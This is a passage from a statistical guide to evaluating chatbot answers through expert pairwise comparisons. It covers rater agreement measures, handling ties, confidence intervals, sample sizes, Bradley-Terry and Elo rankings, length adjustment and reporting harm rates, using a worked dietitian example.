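| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ordered grades or numbers, even with missing verdicts |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered categories, especially lopsided ones |
| Intraclass correlation | Ideally three or more | Scores on a scale |

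**Fleiss' kappa** extends kappa to more than two raters. For each question, the company calculates the share of pairs of dietitians who agreed. This share is 1 if all three chose the same answer and 1/3 if they split two to one, since only one of the three pairs agreed. Suppose they were unanimous on 120 questions and split on 80. Average agreement is then (120 + 80/3) / 200 = 73%. If 60% of all verdicts went to F, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44.

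The company could also say that its dietitians agreed on 60% of questions, counting only those on which all three agreed. Both figures are correct, so evaluators have to explain which one they are reporting. Zec and colleagues reported observed agreement of 84.2% on how the trials assigned patients. This appears to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57), since their kappa and AC1 are consistent with an average pairwise agreement of 89.5%.

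**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For two raters choosing between F and B, alpha is almost the same as kappa when both choose F equally often. If one dietitian skips the questions on kidney disease, the company can still calculate alpha from the verdicts it has. It can also count "none" against "serious" harm as a bigger disagreement than "none" against "minor".

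Weighted versions of the other measures also count larger disagreements between ordered grades more heavily. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

**The intraclass correlation**, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters:

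ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters + leftover variance)

Software offers several versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can give very different results. If one dietitian always scores a point lower than another but puts the answers in the same order, the "consistency" version ignores the gap and the "agreement" version counts it. Versions also differ in whether they describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. If the ICC for one dietitian is 0.30, the ICC for the average of three is 3 × 0.30 / (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.56. Geijer and colleagues consider an ICC impossible to understand unless the report names the version.

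They also advise against using an ordinary correlation in place of these measures, because two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if one rater gives every answer half the marks the other does.

### Counting ties

Ties make percent agreement harder to define. If one dietitian prefers F and another calls a tie, they disagree less than if the second had preferred B. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, allow for this in OpenAI's test of professional work. In their scoring, 1 means that a grader preferred the model's work, 0 means that the grader preferred a human expert's, and 0.5 is a tie. For two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂, agreement is the average of

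1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two raters count as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, by half if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and not at all if they pick opposite winners. On this measure, agreement between professionals judging work from their own occupation averaged 70.8%.

That figure includes chance agreement. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, two graders choosing at random would score 55.6%, because their average difference would be 4/9. Weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable to GDPval because its scores are ordered. GDPval's measure is the observed agreement used in kappa with linear weights. If the verdicts were equally common, that kappa would be (0.708 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.34.

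The rule for ties can change the result a lot. Suppose two dietitians judge all 200 pairs with these results:

| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both choose the same winner | 80 |
| Both call a tie | 30 |
| One chooses a winner, the other calls a tie | 60 |
| They choose opposite winners | 30 |

The two dietitians gave identical verdicts on 110 of 200 pairs, or 55%. Giving half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner raises agreement to 70%. Dropping every pair that either dietitian called a tie leaves 110 pairs, and they agree on 80 of those, or 73%. Half credit also raised the agreement between the two raters in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

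If one dietitian answered "both are equally good" and another answered "both are equally bad", GDPval's measure would count this as full agreement, even though they disagree about whether the client received usable advice. The company should also check how often this happened.

### Why some expert panels agree more than others

How far raters agree depends heavily on how much the systems differ in quality. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, had three specialists score the accuracy of 175 answers about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. The ICC was 0.85, which is unusually high. The answers came from seven models, ranging from GPT-4, which averaged 4.77 out of 5, to a small DeepSeek model, which averaged 2.64. Answers that differ this much are easier to tell apart than two strong ones.

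A narrow range of quality among the answers also lowers the ICC, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose differences between answers produce a variance of 1.5 and the raters add 0.25. The ICC is 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86. If the same raters score only strong models, the variance between answers might drop to 0.1, and the ICC would be 0.1 / 0.35 = 0.29. This helps explain the low alpha in the NYU study, where most of the doctors' scores were 3 or 4.

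The GDPval graders also agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a human expert's. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found the same pattern with language models as judges. These judges agreed least when comparing two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the person, 0.69 for how much it helped the person see the problem differently, and 0.40 for how much it endorsed the person's view. With so few ratings, the last value could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.64. Agreement was lower still in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 experts scored answers about business decisions from 1 to 5. The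 correlation between two experts averaged 0.158 and was negative for some pairs.

Graders tend to disagree less about facts and figures. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders used a detailed rubric to mark AI-built financial models. They rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were correct, and most of their disagreements were about whether someone else could check and maintain the model. The correlation between graders was 0.986, although a correlation would not show whether one grader was consistently harsher.

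Raters can disagree even when a question has a definite answer. Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight doctors to sort 30 invented patients into three classes of heart risk. European guidelines supply a formula and cut-off points for this, but AC2 among the doctors was only 0.44. Weighted kappa with the reference answers was 0.93 for one doctor and 0.15 for another. The paper cites surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly use the formal risk calculators, so some of the eight may have relied on their own judgement. The dietitians would be doing the same if they judged a potassium figure from memory instead of looking it up.

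A high agreement figure may also describe something other than marking answers. *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and legal questions with expert-written rubrics, reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the rubrics' criteria were sound. The experts might have agreed much less about whether an answer met those criteria.

### Disagreement among doctors in HealthBench

None of these panels is large enough to separate the effects of strict doctors, difficult criteria and unclear questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to do so with 60,896 judgments that 186 doctors had made for OpenAI's benchmark. In each, a doctor marked whether an answer met one criterion, such as seeking missing information. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, which Borgohain and Mariathas call cases.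 Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Doctors marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two graders who marked it as met that often but ignored the answers would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). A disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.37 and an AC1 of about 0.65.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the marks, meaning how much they varied between met and not met, among possible sources:

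| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The doctor, because some are stricter in general | 2.4% |
| The criterion, because some are harder to meet | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The doctors' general strictness explained little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven doctors with unusual marking patterns, but removing their marks lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing strict or lenient raters would barely reduce this kind of disagreement. The criterion affected how often answers passed but explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria also explained little.

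#### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern concerned the questions. Doctors had separately labelled some of the conversations by the source of uncertainty. A question might lack context or be ambiguously worded, which a better question could fix, or it might concern an unsettled medical issue.

| Label | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
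| Unsettled medicine only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. They were 28.0 / 72.0 = 0.39 when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 2.55 times as high as the 13.2 / 86.8 = 0.15 when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine was unsettled, the ratio was 1.01, so Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect, though an effect of up to about 25% remains possible.

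Unclear evidence need not lead doctors to disagree, because they can agree that it is unclear and that a good answer should explain this. But if a patient leaves out their age or medicines, each doctor has to guess the missing details, and two doctors may judge the answer with different patients in mind.

The result doesn't prove that adding context would halve disagreement, because nobody tested the same question with and without the missing details. Doctors may have applied criteria about whether the model sought more context more often to incomplete questions, and those criteria had the highest dispute rate of any group, 30.0%. The labels also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and doctors disputed 13.2% of cases even when nothing about the question was uncertain.

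#### What the leftover variance contains

The analysis had no separate term for the individual case, so the unexplained 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between the doctors and real differences in quality between answers, which both doctors may have recognised.

A rough calculation separates disagreement between doctors from differences between answers. For yes-or-no marks, the variance between two doctors marking the same case is half the dispute rate, or about 0.11. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60%. The remaining 22 points of the 81.8% are differences between answers on which doctors tended to agree.

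The study can't explain most of the 60%, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders and no doctor marked the same case twice. A doctor might hold a steady view that others don't share, or might have marked the case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read biopsies with one type of abnormal cell and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's doctors were similarly inconsistent, that would account for much of their disagreement. The pairs that the company shows its dietitians twice would help it estimate how consistent they are.

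Two graders also reveal little about a single case. If doctors in general are evenly divided on it, two of them will still agree half the time. If nine out of ten would mark it as met, two will disagree 18% of the time, and the split won't show which doctor holds the unusual view.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that doctors agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. This finding is hard to interpret because they measured an answer's quality by the share of doctors who passed it, so a case that one of two doctors passed was both borderline and disputed by definition. When they left the case itself out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement.

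### What to do about a split

The dietitians' written reasons should show why they disagreed on many of the 200 questions. The company can collect the questions with a two-to-one split, hide which model won, and sort them by the cause of the disagreement. If the company knew which model won, it might find more fault with the questions that F lost.

#### Adjudicate when someone can check the answer

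Suppose two dietitians choose F because they think its sodium limit is right, and the third rejects it because she thinks the limit is wrong. A guideline can settle this, so another expert should look it up and decide. Santos and colleagues also resolved disagreements when preparing their reference answers. Three senior cardiologists first classified each of the 30 patients alone, then settled their disagreements on 3 of them through a structured discussion.

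A senior colleague can sway a joint decision, as Geijer and colleagues also warn, so the company could instead give a fourth dietitian the two answers, the guideline and the written reasons, without names or the number of votes for each side. It should keep the original verdicts and calculate agreement from those, because raters who have talked until they agree will score 100% however clear or unclear the answers were.

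#### Rewrite the question when information is missing

"Can I still eat bananas?" has no single good answer for a client with kidney disease, because it depends on the client's blood test results. One dietitian may assume that the client's potassium is high and prefer the stricter answer, while another assumes it is normal. The company can add the test result to the question, but it must then collect new answers from both models and new verdicts. Fixing such questions takes less work if the company finds them in the pilot.

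Real clients often leave out important facts, so a test made up only of complete questions would be easier than real use. The company should keep some incomplete questions and give the three dietitians a shared rule for judging them, so that each doesn't make their own assumption about what is missing. For example, the rule could be to prefer an answer that asks for the latest potassium result before setting a limit.

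#### Report the split when experts have different priorities

Raters sometimes disagree even when they have the same facts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, using the same rubric of eight safety and quality factors. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

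Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random carelessness can't explain the disagreement. On one factor alpha was −0.203, meaning scores for the same answer differed more than scores picked at random. This can happen when one rater is always stricter and the answers themselves vary little.

In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An answer that immediately refers someone to a crisis line may seem responsible to the first psychiatrist and dismissive to the second. If they score it 5 and 1, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

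Jafari and colleagues conclude that larger groups of raters can't resolve such disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. A larger panel could measure that, but it would not make the approaches compatible, and averaging would still hide the choice between them. The HealthBench doctors differed far less in general strictness than the psychiatrists did, perhaps because marking a criterion as met or not met leaves less room for such differences than a five-point scale.

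Dietitians can disagree in a similar way. One may prefer a strict potassium limit because it is safer in theory, and another may prefer a looser one because clients abandon strict diets. The company should then describe the disagreement and publish each dietitian's win rate for F alongside the overall figure. It could also decide which approach its product should follow and put that in the instructions. This would probably raise agreement, but the result would then partly reflect the company's choice, so the report should state the rule.

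Sometimes the dietitians will disagree even though their written reasons show no error, missing fact or difference in priorities. The company should leave those verdicts as they are, because sending them back until the dietitians agree would make the result look more certain than the evidence allows.

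## Computing a win rate and its uncertainty

Once the company has dealt with the questions on which its dietitians disagreed, it counts the verdicts. The dietitians preferred F 280 times and B 226 times, and called 94 ties. These counts give four win rates, depending on how the company treats the ties.

### Four ways to count ties

| Rule | Calculation | F | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
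| Strict wins | 280 / 600 | 46.7% | 37.7% | How often did raters find this model's answer better? |
| Ties as half a win | (280 + 47) / 600 | 54.5% | 45.5% | Which model did raters favour overall? |
| Ties dropped | 280 / 506 | 55.3% | 44.7% | When raters saw a difference, how often did this model win? |
| Win or tie | 374 / 600 | 62.3% | 53.3% | How often was this model's answer at least as good? |

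Two equal models would each score 50% if the company counts ties as half a win or drops them. Under the other rules, 50% has no special meaning. F is ahead of B but scores below 50% on strict wins, so B could truthfully be advertised as giving answers at least as good as F's 53.3% of the time.

Published studies use all four rules. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents on research tasks, counts strict wins. The choice of rule hardly matters there because only 10 of 357 comparisons were ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give each model half a point for a tie, as Chatbot Arena does. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties. Meta's figures for LIMA and OpenAI's headline figure for GDPval combine wins and ties.

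Some studies instead subtract the share of losses from the share of wins, as Feng and colleagues did for OpenEvidence. For F, the difference is 46.7 − 37.7 = 9.0 points. Adding half of this difference to 50% gives 54.5%, the win rate when ties count as half a win. By the same conversion, OpenEvidence's lead of 24.7 points on accuracy corresponds to a win rate of about 62%.

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, 30% to 40% were draws. In a sample of these votes, draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. But Lee found more ties between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 11.4% across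 all pairs with enough votes and 21.1% among the closest pairs. Ties probably depend on both the questions and the models. If most of the 94 ties came from simple questions about weight loss, the company has learned little about how F and B compare on harder ones.

The company should choose its rule before it sees the verdicts, and publish all three counts so that readers can apply a different rule. It should also report how many ties were "both equally good" and how many were "both equally bad". Counting ties as half is a sensible choice for F because it uses every verdict and makes 50% the break-even point.

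### An interval for 54.5%

A different set of 200 questions would have given a somewhat different win rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such differences could be. If the company repeated the study many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the method for language models, treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set.

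The simplest calculation treats the 600 verdicts as independent:

1. Score each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0. The average is 0.545.
2. Find the variance, which is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average: (280 × 1 + 94 × 0.25) / 600 − 0.545² = 0.2088.
3. Divide by the number of verdicts and take the square root to get the standard error: √(0.2088 / 600) = 0.0187.
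4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors: 0.545 ± 0.037, or 50.8% to 58.2%.

This interval lies entirely above 50%, so F appears to be better than B. But the verdicts are not independent, because the dietitians gave three on each question. If F's answer about potassium is clearly better, all three verdicts will probably favor it, so the second and third add less information than verdicts on new questions would.

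Suppose the correlation between two dietitians' verdicts on the same question, ρ, is 0.4. With *m* raters per question, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8

The standard error becomes 0.0187 × √1.8 = 0.0250, and the interval becomes 49.6% to 59.4%. This includes 50%, so the company can no longer rule out that the models are equally good. The 600 verdicts contain as much information as 600 / 1.8 = 333 independent ones.

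The company can compute the standard error by averaging the three scores for each question and dividing the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200. The spread of these averages already reflects any correlation between raters, so the company doesn't need to estimate ρ. If several questions came from the same client, the company should group the verdicts by client, since those questions may resemble one another.

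Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. Lee found almost no effect in Chatbot Arena, where nearly every vote on a pair of models concerned a different question.

An interval that includes 50% doesn't show that the models are equal either, because F's true win rate could be 59%. To claim that they are about equal, the company would have to choose a range in advance that counts as about equal, such as 45% to 55%, and then find that the whole interval lies within it.

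#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap finds an interval by simulation. It draws 200 questions at random from the company's 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all three verdicts for each question drawn and calculates the win rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval.

The computer must draw each question with all its verdicts. Drawing single verdicts would treat them as independent and reproduce the narrow interval of 50.8% to 58.2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes drawing whole groups as the standard remedy for such data. If the company sampled a fixed number of questions from each topic, the computer should draw that same number from each topic.

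Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula works well. The bootstrap is more useful when the company drops ties, weights topics by their share of real questions, or ranks several models, because the formulas for those cases are harder to get right.

### Differences between raters

The interval of 49.6% to 59.4% covers the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of dietitians. Suppose F won 62% of comparisons with the first dietitian, 54% with the second and 47.5% with the third. The average is still 54.5%, but another panel might have produced quite a different result.

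If the company treats these three as a random sample of dietitians, the standard error of their average is 4.2 points. With only three people, the multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 36% to 73%. It is this wide because three people provide little information about how much dietitians in general differ. The company can either hire more dietitians and have each one rate fewer questions, or state that its interval applies only to these three.

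More questions would not solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise argues that adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of automatic judge. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated studies in which each rater kept the same habits from one item to the next. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation included those habits.

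Pooling raters with different expertise can also give a precise but misleading win rate. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which one coding expert and two generalists compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and each generalist prefers it 15% of the time. The correct answer wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons, and more verdicts from the same three people would only narrow the interval around 31%.

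Yu and colleagues propose a model that estimates a shared ranking and how each rater departs from it. Fitting the model requires many verdicts per rater. With three dietitians, the company can learn most of what it needs from a table of win rates by topic for each dietitian. The table would show, for example, that a kidney specialist prefers B on kidney disease while the other two prefer F.

### How many questions to ask

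The company should decide on the size of the study before it starts. Suppose it would launch F only if F were better than B, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the study. With one rater per question, the number of questions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (difference from 50%)² = 7.84 × 0.2088 / 0.05² = 655

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With three raters per question and ρ = 0.4, the company needs 655 × 1.8 = 1,179 verdicts, or 393 questions.

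| True win rate | Questions, one rater each | Questions, three raters each | Verdicts, three raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,093 | 2,456 | 7,368 |
| 55% | 655 | 393 | 1,179 |
| 60% | 164 | 98 | 294 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many questions. The actual study, with 200 questions and three raters, had only about an even chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

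Published sample sizes depend on their assumptions. For the same 55% win rate, Lee's formula requires about 1,050 verdicts, because it is set for 90% power and excludes ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also exclude ties but calculate 617, using a one-sided test that can show that F is better than B but not that it is worse. If 39% of verdicts were uninformative, as with the best baseline in their study, the total would rise to 1,012.

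Dropping ties does not necessarily save work, because raters still have to judge the pairs that end in ties. In Chatbot Arena data, Lee estimated that detecting one of the smaller differences between models would take 186 judgements with ties dropped, 300 with ties counted as half, and 385 with ties counted against one model. The 186 excludes the ties. All three figures also seem to come from a formula for yes-or-no verdicts, which overstates how much scores vary when some of them are 0.5. For F, detecting the same difference would take about 661 judgements with ties dropped, about 557 of them decisive, compared with 655 when ties count as half.

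#### One rater or three

Using one rater per question is the cheaper way to estimate a win rate. At ten minutes per verdict and $75 an hour, 655 verdicts cost about $8,200 and 1,179 cost about $14,700. But with one verdict per question, the company can't measure agreement between raters.

As a compromise, three dietitians could rate each of 100 randomly chosen questions, and one dietitian could rate each of the others. When ρ is 0.4, a question with three verdicts provides as much information as 1.67 questions with one verdict each, so the company would need about 488 more questions. The total of 788 verdicts would cost about $9,900. In the average, questions with three verdicts should get 1.67 times the weight of the others.

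Findings on this choice are mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that fewer items with more ratings each can make results more reproducible. For a simple win rate, the formula implies that adding questions is better than adding ratings per question whenever raters' verdicts are correlated and extra questions are free.

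Extra questions often cost money. If a verdict costs *v* and a new question costs *q*, the best number of raters per question is √[(*q* / *v*) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]. A verdict costs $12.50, so if a dietitian charges $25 to write a question, the formula gives √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.7, or about two raters. If the questions come from logs and cost almost nothing, one rater per question is enough.

Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive verdicts to estimate the difference between the models, then using that estimate to set the size of the study. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 verdicts, which implies that the study needs about 731 verdicts. But the interval around that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot hardly narrows down the number required. The company would do better to choose the smallest difference that would change its decision and make the study large enough to detect it.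 Verdicts from an automatic judge can also reduce the number of human verdicts needed, provided the company corrects for the judge's errors.

### Comparing several systems

With three or more models, the company may want one score for each. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that each model *i* has a score *s*ᵢ and that the probability of *i* beating *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

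P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Software finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. Under this model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose F beats its untuned version, U, 64% of the time, and U beats B 40% of the time. The odds are 64/36 = 1.78 and 40/60 = 0.67, so the model predicts odds of 1.78 × 0.67 = 1.19 for F against B, or a win rate of about 54%.

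Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on a different scale. A win rate *p* corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For F, this is 400 × log₁₀(0.545 / 0.455) = 31 points. The interval of 49.6% to 59.4% becomes −3 to 66 points. A 31-point lead means about nine more wins than losses in every hundred comparisons, a smaller advantage than it may sound on a leaderboard with ratings above 1,000.

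Elo updates chess ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. That makes sense for players who improve, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't change between comparisons. *am-ELO* (2025) traces the instability of Elo ratings for language models to these updates. Fitting all the comparisons at once, as Bradley-Terry does, removes the effect of order.

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each tie as half a win for each side, while a version of the model by the statistician Roger Davidson gives ties their own probability. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie in Davidson's version are in the ratio *e*^(*d*/2) : *e*^(−*d*/2) : ν, where a larger ν means more ties. Fitting this version to the dietitians' verdicts on F and B gives *d* = 0.21 and ν = 0.37.

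#### Where one score per model fails

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its untied comparisons with the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Across votes between versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry scores implied. Counting ties as half a win reduced this ratio to 1.19.

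Bakshi and colleagues suggest that raters compare similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better one easier to pick. F and U are closely related, so shared scores could understate the effect of tuning. The company should therefore report the direct comparison between F and U. The problem is minor for the overall ranking, since correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

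Preferences can also go in a circle, which no set of scores can represent. Suppose three dietitians rank the models as follows:

| Dietitian | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | F | B | U |
| Two | B | U | F |
| Three | U | F | B |

Two of the three dietitians prefer F to B, two prefer B to U, and two prefer U to F. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each dietitian's own preferences are consistent. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and clarity in another. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle among three early open models in human votes from Chatbot Arena, though a small number of votes can produce a cycle by chance.

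In a cycle, the choice of baseline determines which model looks best. If the company compares everything with B, F wins 67% of the time and U wins 33%. If it compares everything with F, U wins 67% and B wins 33%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this dependence in rankings by automatic judges, and recommends comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Fitting that model to the three dietitians' judgments would give all the models the same score. A table with the win rate for every pair would also show the cycle.

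### Adjusting for length

If F's answers are longer than B's, some of its wins may be due to length. A common adjustment fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win:

log-odds that F wins = *a* + *b* × (length of F's answer − length of B's answer)

The company then sets the length difference to zero and computes the win rate from *a*. Suppose F's answers average 60 words more than B's, and each extra 100 words raises the log-odds by 0.2. A win rate of 54.5% corresponds to log-odds of 0.18. Subtracting the length effect of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 leaves 0.06, which corresponds to an adjusted win rate of about 51.5%.

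*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made this method popular. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares each model with a fixed baseline, and developers could raise their models' scores by making answers longer. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that adjusting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar adjustment to clinicians' votes in *MedArena*. On their website, 357 clinicians asked their own questions and gave 1,571 verdicts on answers from 12 models. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But once the regression also included headings, lists, bold text and citations, length no longer had a clear effect, while lists and bold text did. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings correlated at 0.96, but the top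 model fell to third after adjustment, so the adjustment still matters to someone choosing among the top three.

The adjustment assumes that length is separate from quality, which is wrong if F's answers are longer because they include the portion sizes a client needs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) abandoned such an adjustment because length was a result of the tuning under study. The same objection applies here because the company also tuned F.

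The method also needs both models to have written long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If F's answer is nearly always the longer one, the regression's estimate for answers of equal length is an extrapolation.

That guess can be badly wrong. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) had GPT-4 write concise answers, and people preferred them to the baseline's only 10.8% of the time. The automatic judge's win rate for them was 16.0% before adjusting for length and 35.2% after, which is much further from the human figure. Developers can also still influence the adjusted score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

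A simpler check is to count only pairs whose answers are similar in length. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compares two versions of a Korean health chatbot on 120 questions. Two raters preferred the new version 66.7% and 68.3% of the time, but its answers were about a third longer. On the 22 questions where the answers' lengths differed by at most 15%, the raters preferred it 59.1% and 50.0% of the time. Length may explain much of the new version's lead, but 22 questions are too few to tell.

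The company should report the unadjusted win rate first, because clients will read the answers at their actual length. It should then report the length-adjusted win rate and the average length of each model's answers.

### Why a win rate is not a pass mark

Because pairwise comparisons don't show how good either answer is, F could have a high win rate and still give dangerous advice.

Raters can prefer a new version of a chatbot even when it is hardly safer than the old one. In a test by Kim and colleagues, two raters preferred the new version about two-thirds of the time, but an automatic judge found critical failures in 13.3% of its answers, compared with 15.0% for the old version. The raters were quality-control staff at the company that made the chatbot and had no clinical training, so they may have missed medical errors.

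Clinicians' preferences can also be a poor guide to safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant the answer was unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. The table shows four of the models, with Bradley-Terry scores for preference.

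| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness ratings below zero | Accuracy ratings below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 (highest) | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-OSS, the model clinicians liked best, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so the table can't show which is safest. Some models had to interpret heart tracings, where almost 90% of ratings recorded a failure. GPT-OSS did not, so those cases can't explain its high rate.

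Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing a clinician's preference whenever the rejected answer had scored higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This makes the ranking more sensitive to safety, but the ranking still only compares models with each other. They also recommend reporting failure rates directly, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to launch.

For F, that means publishing the share of answers with a factual error and the share that could cause serious harm, each with an interval. In the earlier example, 8 of F's 200 answers and 2 of B's were flagged for serious harm. If a second dietitian confirms all the flags, the rates are 4% and 1%, and the interval for F runs from about 2% to 8%. Even if the harmful answers were all to different questions, a split at least this uneven could arise by chance about 11% of the time between equally safe models.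 The flags would then be strong evidence that F sometimes gives dangerous advice, but only weak evidence that it is more dangerous than B.

Before it sees the results, the company should set the highest harm rate it would accept. It may need more answers to test that limit than to compare the models. If dietitians found no harmful answers among 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of answers. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 answers with none harmful.

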